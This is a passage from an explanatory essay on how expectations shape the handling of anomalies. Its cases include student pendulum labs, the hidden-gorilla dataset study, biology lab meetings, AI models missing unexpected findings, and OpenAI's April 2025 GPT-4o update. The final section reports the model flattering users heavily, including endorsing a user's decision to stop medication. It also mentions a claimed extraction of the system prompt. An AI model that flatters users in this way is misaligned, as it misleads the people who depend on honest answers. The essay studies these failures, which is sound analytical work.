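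The surveys matter because a frame that almost everyone shares can't do much to predict which groups will mishandle an anomaly. In the study of lab notes, about 90% of the groups with questionable practices showed a confirmatory aim at some point. The strength of that link depends on how many of the other groups had the same aim. This can't be determined from the notes, because the researchers coded aims only as part of questionable practices, and writing down an aim to confirm was itself one of those practices. The table shows two possibilities, based on 32 groups with questionable practices, 29 of which had a confirmatory aim.

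| Assumed share of all 107 groups aiming to confirm | Questionable practices among groups aiming to confirm | Questionable practices among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 29 of 71 (41%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| 90% | 29 of 96 (30%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |

Knowing a group's aim would be very informative if two-thirds of the groups wanted to confirm the formula, but almost useless if nine-tenths did. The word "overwhelmingly" in the 2020 study suggests a figure closer to nine-tenths, although a belief about labs in general may not apply to a particular group on a particular day.

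### What lab notes leave out

The researchers treat their percentages as lower bounds because students do not write everything down. In the 2020 study, videos showed more frequent questionable practices than the notes had suggested. A recording can easily catch remarks that may never reach a notebook, such as Group F's wish to get its beach ball result closer to 9.8. Students can also leave investigations out of their notes, for instance when they check the string and find nothing wrong.

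The notes also don't show whether a group ignored an anomaly or never had a clear one. Sixty-seven of the 107 groups did not measure precisely enough to distinguish the periods. Some may have stopped improving their timing because the periods already matched, as the formula predicted. If so, their expectation kept the anomaly from appearing in their data, and their notes would look like those of a group that ran out of time.

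Instruction may affect what students record. At one institution, the share of groups with questionable practices differed significantly between two semesters. The researchers attribute the difference to instruction because the student population was similar, but they could not tell whether the teaching changed what students did or only what they reported.

### Grades, past schooling and wanting to leave

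Students handed in their notes for a grade, which each group shared. A student who believes the grade depends on getting the right answer has a reason to produce that answer, whatever they think experiments are for. Smith and colleagues suspected that Ali and Ben expected the instructor to judge them on how well they had verified the formula. The Cornell version of the lab rewards students for their process and explanation, so students there who fudged their data for marks had misunderstood the grading. But that misunderstanding is itself a belief about what is going on in the lab, so it is hard to separate from framing.

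To separate the effect of grades from the effect of knowing the answer, a study could keep the grading the same and withhold the answer. Descamps and colleagues report that instructors at the University of Washington Bothell ask whether the period depends on the angle and introduce the formula only after students hand in their notes. If these students manipulated their data much less than students who had the formula from the start, grades alone could not explain the difference. The comparison would need similar students in both classes, and some would still remember the formula from school.

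Impatience could also explain why students changed or reinterpreted their data. Descamps, Jeon and Hammer (2022), in *A case of productive confirmation framing in an introductory lab*, point out that the 2020 study found a "desire to be done" alongside confirmatory framing. Getting the expected answer is usually the quickest way to finish a lab. Descamps and colleagues also cite earlier research by Lippmann in which students who expected to confirm known results found labs useless and often blamed odd data on human error without looking further. Students like these might abandon an anomaly even if they had no opinion about the formula.

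Past schooling is probably a source of students' framing more than a competing explanation. It may also have taught them, correctly, that when a school experiment disagrees with the textbook, the student has usually made a mistake. Descamps and colleagues (2024) describe a student, Caleigh, who reasoned that because every group had the same procedure, any deviation must be an error. Her inference was sensible given her experience, but it fails in the pendulum lab because the designers chose a case where careful measurements do depart from the formula.

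Students' earlier schooling does not seem to determine their behaviour permanently. *Confirming what we already know* (Stein, Smith and Holmes, 2018), a poster presenting an earlier analysis of 92 of the groups, included a preliminary look at later labs in the same course and found no evidence of these biases there. By then, the students had taken part in a class discussion of why the formula fails. They may have stopped trying to confirm formulas, or learned what not to write in their notes.

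## Labs where framing and investigation came apart

Three students at Tufts University expected, as Ali and Ben had, that a pendulum's angle of release would not affect its period. Their data also contradicted this, but they spent much of a session looking for the cause of the difference instead of obscuring it. Descamps and colleagues (2024) argue that the students did this because they trusted the expected answer. At Cornell, an instructor persuaded most of a class to stop trying to confirm explanations, but this did not make most of the students more willing to follow their data. These two cases are the best evidence against a simple link between framing and investigation.

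### Three students who trusted Galileo

The Tufts lab took place in spring 2021, with Holly and Peter in the room and Judy on a video call. The instructions described Galileo's claim that a pendulum's period does not depend on its mass or amplitude (how far it swings). In the second week, students had to improve their precision and give an "unambiguous statement" of whether their results were consistent with Galileo's model. This group had chosen to test amplitude.

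They released the pendulum from 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, with five trials at each angle. In each trial they timed five swings and divided by five. They estimated their timing uncertainty at 0.2 s, or 0.04 s per swing. The period rose slightly with the angle, as Peter remembered it doing the week before. Holly asked whether the period wasn't supposed to change. Peter said it should stay the same, so something they were doing must be changing it. Holly suspected friction and reached up to see whether the string was moving back and forth, but it wasn't.

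Judy disagreed with both of them, saying "the correlation is too strong to ignore". Peter conceded that the data pointed to a small effect, but said in theory there shouldn't be one. He and Holly kept looking for an error while Judy began a graph.

They wanted to find an error that fitted the pattern, which students who simply blame "human error" do not have to do. So Peter asked whether a slow release would matter more from a greater height, because a delay that was the same at every angle could not make the period rise with the angle.

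Judy's graph was a perfectly straight line, and Holly announced, apparently as a joke, that they had disproved Galileo. Peter saw that the axes were wrong. The researchers suspect that the spreadsheet had ignored the periods and plotted the four angles against the numbers 1 to 4. Judy called herself silly, asked someone else to take over, and said less and less after that. When the next graph seemed to dip at 30°, she attributed the dip to error, but Peter found that the angles were in the wrong order.

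Holly noticed on a correct graph that the results for 30° and 40° were closer together than those for 10° and 20°. She wondered whether small swings were harder to time, and Peter thought they might be. They then added a trend line, which Holly said was "unfortunately" not very horizontal. Peter extended the vertical axis to run from 0 to 2 seconds, which made the line look almost flat. Holly suggested showing both versions.

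They presented both to the class a week later. Peter said the change was well within their 0.04 s margin of error, and Judy said the data fitted Galileo's model. A classmate, Jen, asked why the period rose so steadily. Peter admitted he didn't really know. He said the trend had seemed too consistent to ignore, but they had assumed it came from how they were measuring.

### How good was their investigation?

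Their data were better than they realized. They measured a swing from 40° as taking 0.042 s longer than one from 10°, close to the difference of roughly 0.037 s that theory predicts for a pendulum with a period of about 1.3 s.

As the researchers point out, 0.042 is not within 0.04. Peter was also making the wrong comparison, because 0.04 s was the uncertainty of a single trial and the students had averaged five trials at each angle. Averaging cuts the uncertainty to 0.04/√5, or about 0.0179 s. The t′ statistic that Cornell students use would then be

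t′ = 0.042 / √(0.0179² + 0.0179²) ≈ 1.7

which counts as inconclusive. If their timing was really good to 0.1 s, t′ would be about 3.3, a clear difference. The spread of the five trials at each angle would have helped them decide which figure was closer to the truth.

Descamps and colleagues judge that "most—but not quite all" of the episode was productive. That seems fair for the graphs, which the students corrected twice, and for the check on the string, but it is generous for the rest of the troubleshooting. In the recorded episode, the students began by investigating the anomaly but ended up explaining it away with ideas about the release and the timing that they never tested. They could have let go of the pendulum in a different way and seen whether the trend changed.

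The researchers explain the productive part by saying that Holly and Peter were sure the period should not change, so a change was a real problem that needed a cause. This is plausible, since a student with no expectation might have written down a small increase without investigating it.

But Judy did not share their frame at first, and she may have contributed as much to the troubleshooting as the frame did. The researchers describe the expectation that any explanation must fit the data, which they trace to her objection, as crucial to what the group did well. The students' reasoning also got worse after she withdrew. Smith and colleagues report a very different conversation between Ben and a classmate, Cara, who told him that one way of measuring had made her group's two periods distinguishable and that human error was the likely reason.

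In another pendulum lab, an instructor told students to convince him with evidence, but some still mishandled their data. Descamps and colleagues suggest that Judy's objection worked better because she was a fellow student with no authority over the others, so it sounded like an invitation to work together.

The confirmation frame also limited what Holly and Peter looked for. Every cause they proposed was a fault in the experiment. Looking for faults works well when an anomaly is an error. When the anomaly is real, it helps only if people run out of likely faults and start to doubt the expected answer. Holly and Peter ran out of ideas but still assumed there was a fault.

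### An instructor who argued against confirming

*Instructing nontraditional physics labs* (Sundstrom et al., 2023) reports on a recorded Cornell class of 19 students in seven groups. One group found a clear difference between the periods at 10° and 20°. The instructor listed possible explanations on the board, gave each group one to test, and told the class that the only way to investigate something is to try to prove it wrong. In an interview several years later, the instructor said the aim had been to get students to design experiments that could prove an explanation wrong, whatever the result.

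The researchers classified each stretch of work by whether the students had a result in mind and whether they were using the experiment to learn something (their epistemic agency). Students trying to confirm or disprove an explanation could therefore have either high or low agency. Those with high agency were willing to change their minds.

The instructor largely succeeded in changing what students expected to find. Five of the seven groups tried to falsify their explanation at some point, and students across the class spent roughly half of the hour-long activity expecting to falsify it. But they spent about a third of the activity expecting this with low agency, having settled on the result in advance, and only about a fifth expecting it with high agency. High-agency frames of all kinds took up about a third of the time and dominated in only two groups.

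Three students, Alex, Mike and Faru, were testing whether the difference arose because the pendulum did not swing in a flat plane. Alex designed an experiment to show that this was the cause. The instructor said it would be easier to prove that it wasn't, suggested a simpler experiment, and came back to add that their grade would not depend on being right. Once they were taking measurements, the students still wanted a particular result, but it was now the opposite one. Mike said "We have to falsify this" and worried that the data would not.

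Another group was testing whether tension in the string explained the difference. The students first expected to confirm that it did, but were willing to judge the result by t′, and after talking with the instructor they were asking an open question. The instructor then told them they only had to prove that tension wasn't the source. They spent the rest of the activity trying to do that, and so leaned towards concluding that tension "may not" be the source. The instructor had treated them as if they were still trying to confirm something, and they ended up with less agency than before.

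A third group had to test whether the textbook's small-angle approximation was responsible. It was, so an instruction to disprove this hypothesis pointed the students away from the right answer. One student wanted to prove it and another wanted to disprove it, and the group collected no data for more than 40 minutes. With time running out, the instructor told them that any experiment on the hypothesis would be good enough.

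Sundstrom and colleagues think the instructor may have conflated changing students' predictions with giving them more authority over the evidence. Students may also find it easier to change a prediction on request than to take on that authority. These groups did respond to their instructor, whereas Group F in the beach ball lab kept returning to the expected answer despite repeated prompts.

The only group that kept high agency throughout had found the difference in its own data. The group testing tension had seen no difference and asked whether it should use someone else's results. People may be more inclined to investigate an anomaly they have seen themselves. Or the students who measured carefully enough to find the difference may have been the most engaged from the start.

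The researchers conclude that productive engagement does not depend on whether students predict a result. This follows partly from their definitions, since they infer agency from students' behaviour regardless of the prediction. But they did find students who predicted a result and still engaged productively. One group expected to confirm its explanation and changed its prediction when the evidence contradicted it. However, the group was testing a suggestion from a classmate or instructor, which is easier to give up than a claim by Galileo.

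### How a course sets the frame

Ali and Ben eventually changed how they thought about labs, but too late to affect their experiment. In the end-of-class discussion, other groups explained that better measurements had exposed the approximation in the formula. Ali looked concerned and both students rechecked the formula, but they handed in their notes unchanged. Six months later, Ben said he had learned to look at the data without preconceived ideas and would now call their result inconclusive. Ali said it was important to explore why data go in an unexpected direction, although she still saw labs mainly as a way to verify models. Smith and colleagues suggest that surprising students in this way may shift their frames rapidly. They did not check the interviews against the students' later lab work.

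A change of course can also have the opposite effect. Smith and Holmes (2020), in *Let's just pretend*, deliberately paired two students, Anders and Jesper, who had been enthusiastic in labs that taught experimentation and were now starting a course whose labs reinforced the lectures. The instructions specified every experimental decision, and students got marks for completing the questions.

Before the session began, Anders and Jesper were testing whether foam peanuts stuck to the part of a plastic rod they had rubbed, and they repeated the test to check the result. Early in the session, they departed from the instructions to find out whether a charged rod had to touch an electroscope, which detects charge, for the effect to last. They then found that this was the next step on the sheet. About halfway through, they started getting answers from a group that had finished.

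Near the end, as classmates were leaving, a neighbouring group mentioned that a bulb that was supposed to light up didn't. Jesper tried to build up more charge, but Anders said "let's just pretend that it happens". They dealt with the anomaly by inventing the expected result, and said into the researchers' microphone that the bulb was glowing.

Smith and Holmes think that watching other students leave prompted the change. The grading and detailed instructions would also have encouraged it, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The researchers present the work as preliminary and do not generalize beyond these two students. Still, Anders and Jesper had the same skills throughout the session, so a lack of skill can't explain why they stopped investigating.

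Lab designers can also use students' expectations deliberately. In *Lessons from pendulums*, Descamps and colleagues compare the pendulum labs they teach or helped to design at Cornell, Tufts and the University of Washington Bothell.

| | Cornell | Tufts | Washington Bothell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students investigate | Whether a model's formula holds | Whether Galileo was right | Whether amplitude affects the period |
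| Expected answer in the task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written help with statistics | Histograms and t′ | None | Histograms and t′ |

The designers at Cornell and Tufts want students to arrive expecting to confirm the formula or Galileo's claim. When the data disagree, students should have a real reason to reduce their uncertainty and to ask how far to trust an authority. Students at Bothell are less likely to have heard of either, so the task there does not mention them. The approach at Cornell and Tufts relies on the productive confirmation framing that Holly and Peter showed for part of their session. It has risks, and Tufts staff added a request to be honest about data after seeing students set their own evidence aside.

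The wording of instructions can also rule out a reasonable conclusion. The 2024 study suggests that Holly, Judy and Peter never considered calling their result inconclusive partly because their instructions, unlike Ali and Ben's, required a definite answer. Through the comparison, the Tufts designers realized they had assumed that students could work out sensible statistics for themselves. They have since added more work on data analysis.

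The comparison explains the designers' reasoning but does not measure how many students investigated anomalies under each version. Even if it did, the universities differ in their students, instructors and session lengths, and those differences, rather than the wording, might explain any difference in results.

*Secret objectives* (2019) describes a more direct approach, in which instructors tell students in advance that their data will differ from the prediction. Students are then unlikely to miss the anomaly, but they also expect to find one. That expectation can cause problems, as with the Cornell students who thought they had to falsify something.

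Labs can also give students research problems with no textbook answer. *Design and Initial Evaluation of a Photovoltaics-focused Course-based Undergraduate Research Experience* (2026) found that students in one such physics course gave advice on handling unexpected outcomes in 37% of their reports. One report described a problem that turned out to affect many groups and probably came from manufacturing. Comparing results between groups was a useful check. However, the reports contain only what students chose to write, which may not match what they did.

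### When a confirmation frame helps

These studies suggest that a confirmation frame leads to investigation when people take their data seriously and have the time, skill and authority to pursue a mismatch. Holly, Judy and Peter had time and the freedom to run the experiment as they chose, and they took the trend seriously for most of the session, but they lacked the skill to judge correctly whether 0.042 s was a real difference. Ali and Ben had taken college-level physics at school and understood t′ well enough to lower it on purpose. Their instructor invited them to question the formula, but they would not accept the data as evidence against it. Anders and Jesper had the skill and were curious at the start of the session, but they were short of time and their course gave them no reason to investigate.

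This condition fits the cases well partly because it has four requirements and there are only a handful of groups, so when an investigation failed, it is nearly always possible to find a requirement that was missing. Researchers could use "taking the data seriously" as a predictor if they asked students beforehand what result would change their minds. The group testing tension had in effect answered that question when it planned how to interpret t′.

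The researchers also chose several of these students, like Ali and Ben, because they were unusual. Descamps and colleagues picked the Tufts episode because the students seemed to be confirming a known result and doing science at the same time. Smith and Holmes picked two of the keenest students from the previous semester. Cases like these can show that something is possible. The Tufts episode refutes the claim that a confirmation frame always prevents investigation, but it doesn't show how often such a frame helps, and even there the students ended up accepting the answer they had expected.

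## Researchers and a hidden gorilla: does a stated hypothesis hide the unexpected?

In most of the student labs, researchers inferred a group's frame from what its members said and did, but the computational biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher set the frame themselves. They gave students a dataset that hid a picture of a gorilla and asked only some of them to test hypotheses. Those students found the gorilla less often, but the experiment was small and the hypotheses may not have been the reason. More encouragingly, in studies of working biologists, the scientists usually blamed their methods for unexpected results but still followed up most of those results.

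### Thirty-three students and a gorilla

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) asked whether having a hypothesis could make someone analysing data miss the unexpected. The idea came from a well-known psychology experiment in which people watch a video and count the passes made by one basketball team. About half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit who stops in the middle of the scene and pounds their chest.

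Their participants, students in a statistics course at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, received two files, one for men and one for women, listing the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count of 1,786 people. One group had to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that women who walk more have a lower BMI, and that men who walk more have a higher one. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what it concluded from the data. Yanai and Lercher had invented the numbers so that anyone who plotted steps against BMI would see a waving gorilla.

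| | Found the gorilla | Missed it | Share who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses to test | 5 | 14 | 26% |
| No hypotheses | 9 | 5 | 64% |

Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were "almost five times more likely" to discover the gorilla. That figure is a ratio of odds (9 to 5 versus 5 to 14). The share of students who found the gorilla was about 2.4 times as high among those without a hypothesis as among those with one.

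The groups differed by 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 62 points, so the true effect could be very large or too small to matter much. The published P value of 0.034 is one-sided, meaning it covers only differences in the predicted direction. The two-sided value is about 0.040. If one more student in the hypothesis group had spotted the gorilla, the one-sided value would have been 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

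Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a blog post by the methodologists Wagenmakers and Gronau, reaches a similar view by a different method. They calculated that the data are about six times more likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should therefore be about 86% confident in the effect. Wagenmakers and Gronau find the effect plausible but call the evidence modest.

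The total of 33 students also excludes 11 who never started the exercise or soon gave up. The odds of dropping out were about twice as high in the hypothesis group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). But with a quarter of the original 44 students missing, the two remaining groups may have differed in persistence as well as in their instructions.

### What the hypotheses changed

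The hypotheses probably made students less likely to find the gorilla by making a plot unnecessary. Students could test all three hypotheses without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher found that those with hypotheses very often didn't plot it. Many of the students who missed the gorilla therefore never had it on their screens. They resembled an evaluator who gets the expected score and doesn't open the transcripts, rather than one who sees an anomaly and explains it away.

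It is less clear that having a hypothesis was what mattered. Students in the first group had more to do, and may have felt finished once they had done it. The wording may have differed too. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post that quotes the instructions, has the first group choosing tests and calculating P values, while the second was told "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?" If those quotations are accurate, the second group had an explicit invitation to look around. (The post also gives a total of 164 students, far more than the published figure, so its details need some caution.)

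The students also had no particular reason to believe the three hypotheses. They may have treated the assignment more as a list of tasks to complete than as an attempt to confirm something. A third group could help separate these explanations if its members had to calculate three averages, with no hypotheses, before saying what else they noticed. If they missed the gorilla as often as the hypothesis group did, the list of tasks would be the more likely cause.

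### Can anyone look at data without expectations?

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that "hypothesis-free" analysis does not exist. They argued that even a casual look at data, like the choice of a statistical tool, depends on some expectation about what might be interesting. In their view, a bad hypothesis can mislead researchers, but the remedy is a better hypothesis.

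They also criticized the gorilla, which they thought had no more bearing on health data than a gorilla-shaped cloud has on meteorology. They compared the experimenter to a magician who hides one thing, directs the audience's attention to another and then reveals what the audience missed. Any scene contains countless things that people don't notice, and most of them don't matter.

In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) accepted that analysts need background knowledge but distinguished it from a hypothesis, which they defined as an idea that someone sets out to test. They intended the distraction because they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract. The gorilla served only to show whether students had plotted the data, and plots of real data reveal clusters, outliers and trends that reverse within subgroups.

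The two sides then disagreed about an episode from the research of Denis Noble, one of the critics. His colleagues had found an electrical current in the heart that they called "funny" because it behaved strangely. Yanai and Lercher presented this as a surprise that came from the data, not from a hypothesis. In *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) replied that many currents behave the same way, and that this one was odd only because an existing model had predicted it would reverse direction at certain voltages, and it did not.

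Felin and colleagues are right that a result is an anomaly only relative to some expectation. But both groups of students presumably knew what an ordinary scatterplot and a gorilla look like. The groups differed in what they had been asked to do, and the philosophical objection does not explain that difference away. The cloud comparison is also weak, because a gorilla in a plot of health records shows that somebody made the records up, which matters more than any correlation in them.

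The magician objection does limit the 74% miss rate, which applies to this gorilla and this assignment and doesn't measure how often hypotheses conceal real discoveries. The exchange also suggests that evaluators might notice more if they had more expectations, because someone who has written down what a normal transcript should look like, as well as the score they expect, has more ways to be surprised.

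### Related experiments with people

The student experiment appears to have no published replication. The closest study is *Jurassic Mark* (2021), in which online participants made a judgment about scatterplots, one of which contained a dinosaur. When the plots were visible for one second, 14 of 15 people missed the dinosaur, and at 2.5 seconds 11 of 18 did. Failing to plot the data cannot explain these misses, because participants were shown the plots, but they had much less time to look than an analyst would. Some of the people who reported the dinosaur also reported things that were not there, including a gorilla.

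Felin and colleagues cite an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They expect that radiologists asked to look for something unusual would have found it.

Nartker (2024) found that people who say they noticed nothing in such experiments still have some sensitivity to what they missed, and that they tend to answer no when unsure. People may therefore have vaguely seen some of the anomalies they didn't report, but not thought them worth mentioning.

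Expectations can also affect how people read a plot. In another experiment, Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed people invented data on wealth and happiness. The overall trend was negative, but within each age group it was positive, so either reading was defensible. Of the 119 people who expected a positive correlation, 42 (35%) concluded that there was one, compared with 7 (13%) of the 52 who expected a negative one.

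### AI models and the same dataset

At least two bloggers gave the gorilla dataset to AI models in early 2025, but neither repeated the comparison between groups. *Your AI can't see gorillas* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only the open question. Both plotted the data and then reported averages and correlations. Shown an image of the plot, GPT-4o called it an accidental "artistic pattern" and offered to redraw it differently. Claude didn't name the gorilla either, but it gave the warning an analyst most needed, that the data looked artificial and shouldn't be used to draw conclusions. *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset* reports that OpenAI's data analysis tool produced a highly significant difference in BMI between men and women, and interpreted a direct question about the gorilla figuratively.

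*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) is a better test of instructions. Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a lung. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report everything clinically significant. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. They never mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

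One objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause the blindness in the human experiments. This is a fair answer for the nodule work-up, where a good radiologist would mention a life-threatening finding anyway, but it is less convincing when the models were told to report nothing else. One leading model in the wider study reliably reported safety problems despite a narrow task, so the effect was not universal. In a test on 24 cases, a second AI reviewer given an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding.

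*Beyond the Task* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study using chest scans. A model searching for nodules mentioned an inserted gorilla in only 1 of 24 runs, but models from the same family named it every time they reviewed only the slice that contained it.

Expectations about the answer, rather than the task, seem to mislead newer models less than they misled older ones. For *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025), researchers altered 11 familiar datasets, for example by reversing the usual link between a car's horsepower and its fuel efficiency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plotted the altered car data but still described the usual link. By June 2026, the software company Posit (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 73% on bluffbench, the benchmark that grew out of this work.

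A month later Posit (2026) introduced a harder version with subtle faults, such as readings from a stuck sensor, and the best models noticed only 16% of them. Posit thinks the models could not see these faults, because they reliably reported more obvious versions of them. Models were much less likely to notice a fault when they had added a fitted line to the plot without being asked. The line may have drawn attention to the expected trend, or models may have added lines mostly to plots where the fault was harder to see.

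### Unexpected results in biology labs

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied scientists by attending and recording their weekly lab meetings. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Dunbar and two colleagues analysed 12 meetings at three leading molecular biology labs in the United States. The scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and more than half of the results contradicted their predictions.

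| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected results | 223 | 53% of all results |
| Scientists first blamed the method | 196 | 88% of unexpected results |
| Scientists first offered a theoretical explanation | 27 | 12% of unexpected results |
| Scientists followed up | 154 | 69% of unexpected results |
| The unexpected result came back | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Scientists then offered a theoretical explanation | 51 | 61% of those that came back |

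The scientists typically first suggested that something had gone wrong with the procedure, such as the incubation temperature. They then repeated the experiment, changed the method or compared the result with control conditions in other experiments. When the anomaly came back, they were five times as likely as before to consider that their theory might need changing.

The same researchers found a similar effect of repetition in a controlled experiment with 32 participants. Participants read either a plausible account of how a red pill could make patients happy or an account that gave the pill no direct link to mood, then saw data on whether it worked. At first, they gave less weight to a strong effect if they had no reason to expect it. By the time they had seen data on 40 patients, this discounting was no longer statistically detectable.

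Colleagues may also help, though the evidence is less direct. Baker (1994) analysed four meetings of an immunology lab for *How Scientists Reason*, a thesis that Dunbar supervised. Presenters reasoned more about unexpected findings than expected ones, other lab members joined in at length, and both came up with more new hypotheses about the unexpected findings. A colleague can ask for a check that the presenter would have skipped, much as Judy's objection prompted one in the Tufts pendulum lab. But neither study compared labs that held such meetings with labs that didn't.

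The labs were successful, and the counts include only anomalies that somebody noticed and brought to a meeting. The researchers also did not measure framing. Still, the scientists' record adds to the Tufts evidence that people who expect one result can investigate a different one.

### Why blaming the method first is often right

Of the 154 anomalies that scientists in these labs followed up, 103, or two-thirds, looked like errors. Seventy did not come back, and the scientists still blamed the method for the other 33 after seeing the result again. The true share of errors could be higher or lower, because a real effect can fail to reappear in a badly run repeat, and the scientists may have chosen to follow up the most promising anomalies.

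A made-up example shows why one odd result should usually not overturn a well-supported theory. Suppose a biologist is 95% sure of a theory. If it is right, mistakes will still produce an odd result 20% of the time, and if it is wrong, an odd result will appear 80% of the time. The chance that the theory is wrong after one odd result is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

A mistake is still by far the more likely explanation. But a second odd result raises the probability that the method is not at fault to 46%, and a third raises it to 77%, so the biologist would be wrong to keep blaming the method, even though that was the right judgment at first.

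This calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. If an incubator is always two degrees too warm, repeating the experiment will reproduce the error. Evaluators who rerun an AI test with a faulty grader have the same problem. They learn more by changing the part they suspect, or by running a case with a known correct result.

### When it becomes dismissal

Blaming an unexpected result on the method becomes dismissal when nobody checks the method. The biologists did not follow up 69 of their unexpected results. Even if these included all 27 results with an early theoretical explanation, the scientists blamed at least 42 on the method without any recorded follow-up, or about a fifth of all the anomalies. Some of those decisions will have been sensible, since a lab cannot repeat everything. Baker cites Chinn and Brewer's list of seven ways people respond to anomalous data.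 One is to leave the anomaly open for a later explanation, which is not dismissal.

The mere possibility of error can lead people to dismiss correct feedback. In an experiment by Gorman that Baker describes, people tried to discover a rule, and some were told that the feedback might contain mistakes, although it never did. Among people instructed to look for evidence against their ideas, those who believed the feedback might be wrong were less likely to find the rule. They blamed error for feedback that contradicted their ideas and lost time double-checking it.

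What people do with an anomaly may depend on whether they treat it as a problem to explain. Global Cognition, a website about reasoning research, describes an experiment by Dunbar in which students investigated how genes are controlled and got results that contradicted their hypothesis. None of the students who kept looking for support for their hypothesis found the real mechanism, while those who set out to explain the surprising results tended to find it. However, the students chose their own goals, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to switch to explaining the results.

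Scientists also tend to check only the results they dislike. In Dunbar's labs, they typically went straight to the next planned experiment after an expected result, but looked for faults after an unexpected one. They probably wouldn't have noticed a wrong incubation temperature if it happened to produce the result they predicted.

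## OpenAI's GPT-4o update: testers' doubts set against good scores

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some of its expert testers had reported that the model felt off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from automated tests and trials with users. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's testers had noticed an anomaly before launch, whereas in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests nobody noticed signs of live internet access for months.

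### From testing to withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts in the week of the withdrawal. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. (Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them to win their approval.) The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, disclosed the testers' doubts. More detail comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

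Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily with it.

HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model to assess its behavior. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off, according to one of its members. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

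OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

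The restored version, from late March, was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. A trial comparing HH with that version could therefore show only how HH differed from a model that already flattered people.

### What each check could detect

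The first two columns of the table summarize OpenAI's description of its checks, and the third is an inference from it.

| Check | What it covered | Could it reveal flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to set prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Only if a test scored flattery, and none did |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Only if flattery led to a dangerous answer on one of those topics |
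| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, usage | Only if users disliked it |
| Vibe checks | Experienced staff's impressions | Yes, but without a number |

OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. HH violated that rule, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public test sets. However, much of the research Georgetown Law cites concerns models that adopt a user's opinions, so an existing test might have missed some of HH's lavish praise.

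Testing the changes one at a time did not reveal the problem either. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it and found an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI does not say whether the testers and trial users had the system prompt used at launch, so its checks may not have covered everything it released.

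### Was it reasonable to trust the users?

It can be sensible to trust data from users over the impressions of a few testers. People who know a model well may dislike any change to its tone, and OpenAI says that some of its testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Users' fondness for agreeable models is also real. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected until the company restored it, and it remained in ChatGPT until February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). (They were not defending HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.)

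But the A/B results were poor evidence about flattery, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get them in a trial, whether its answers are useful or flattering.

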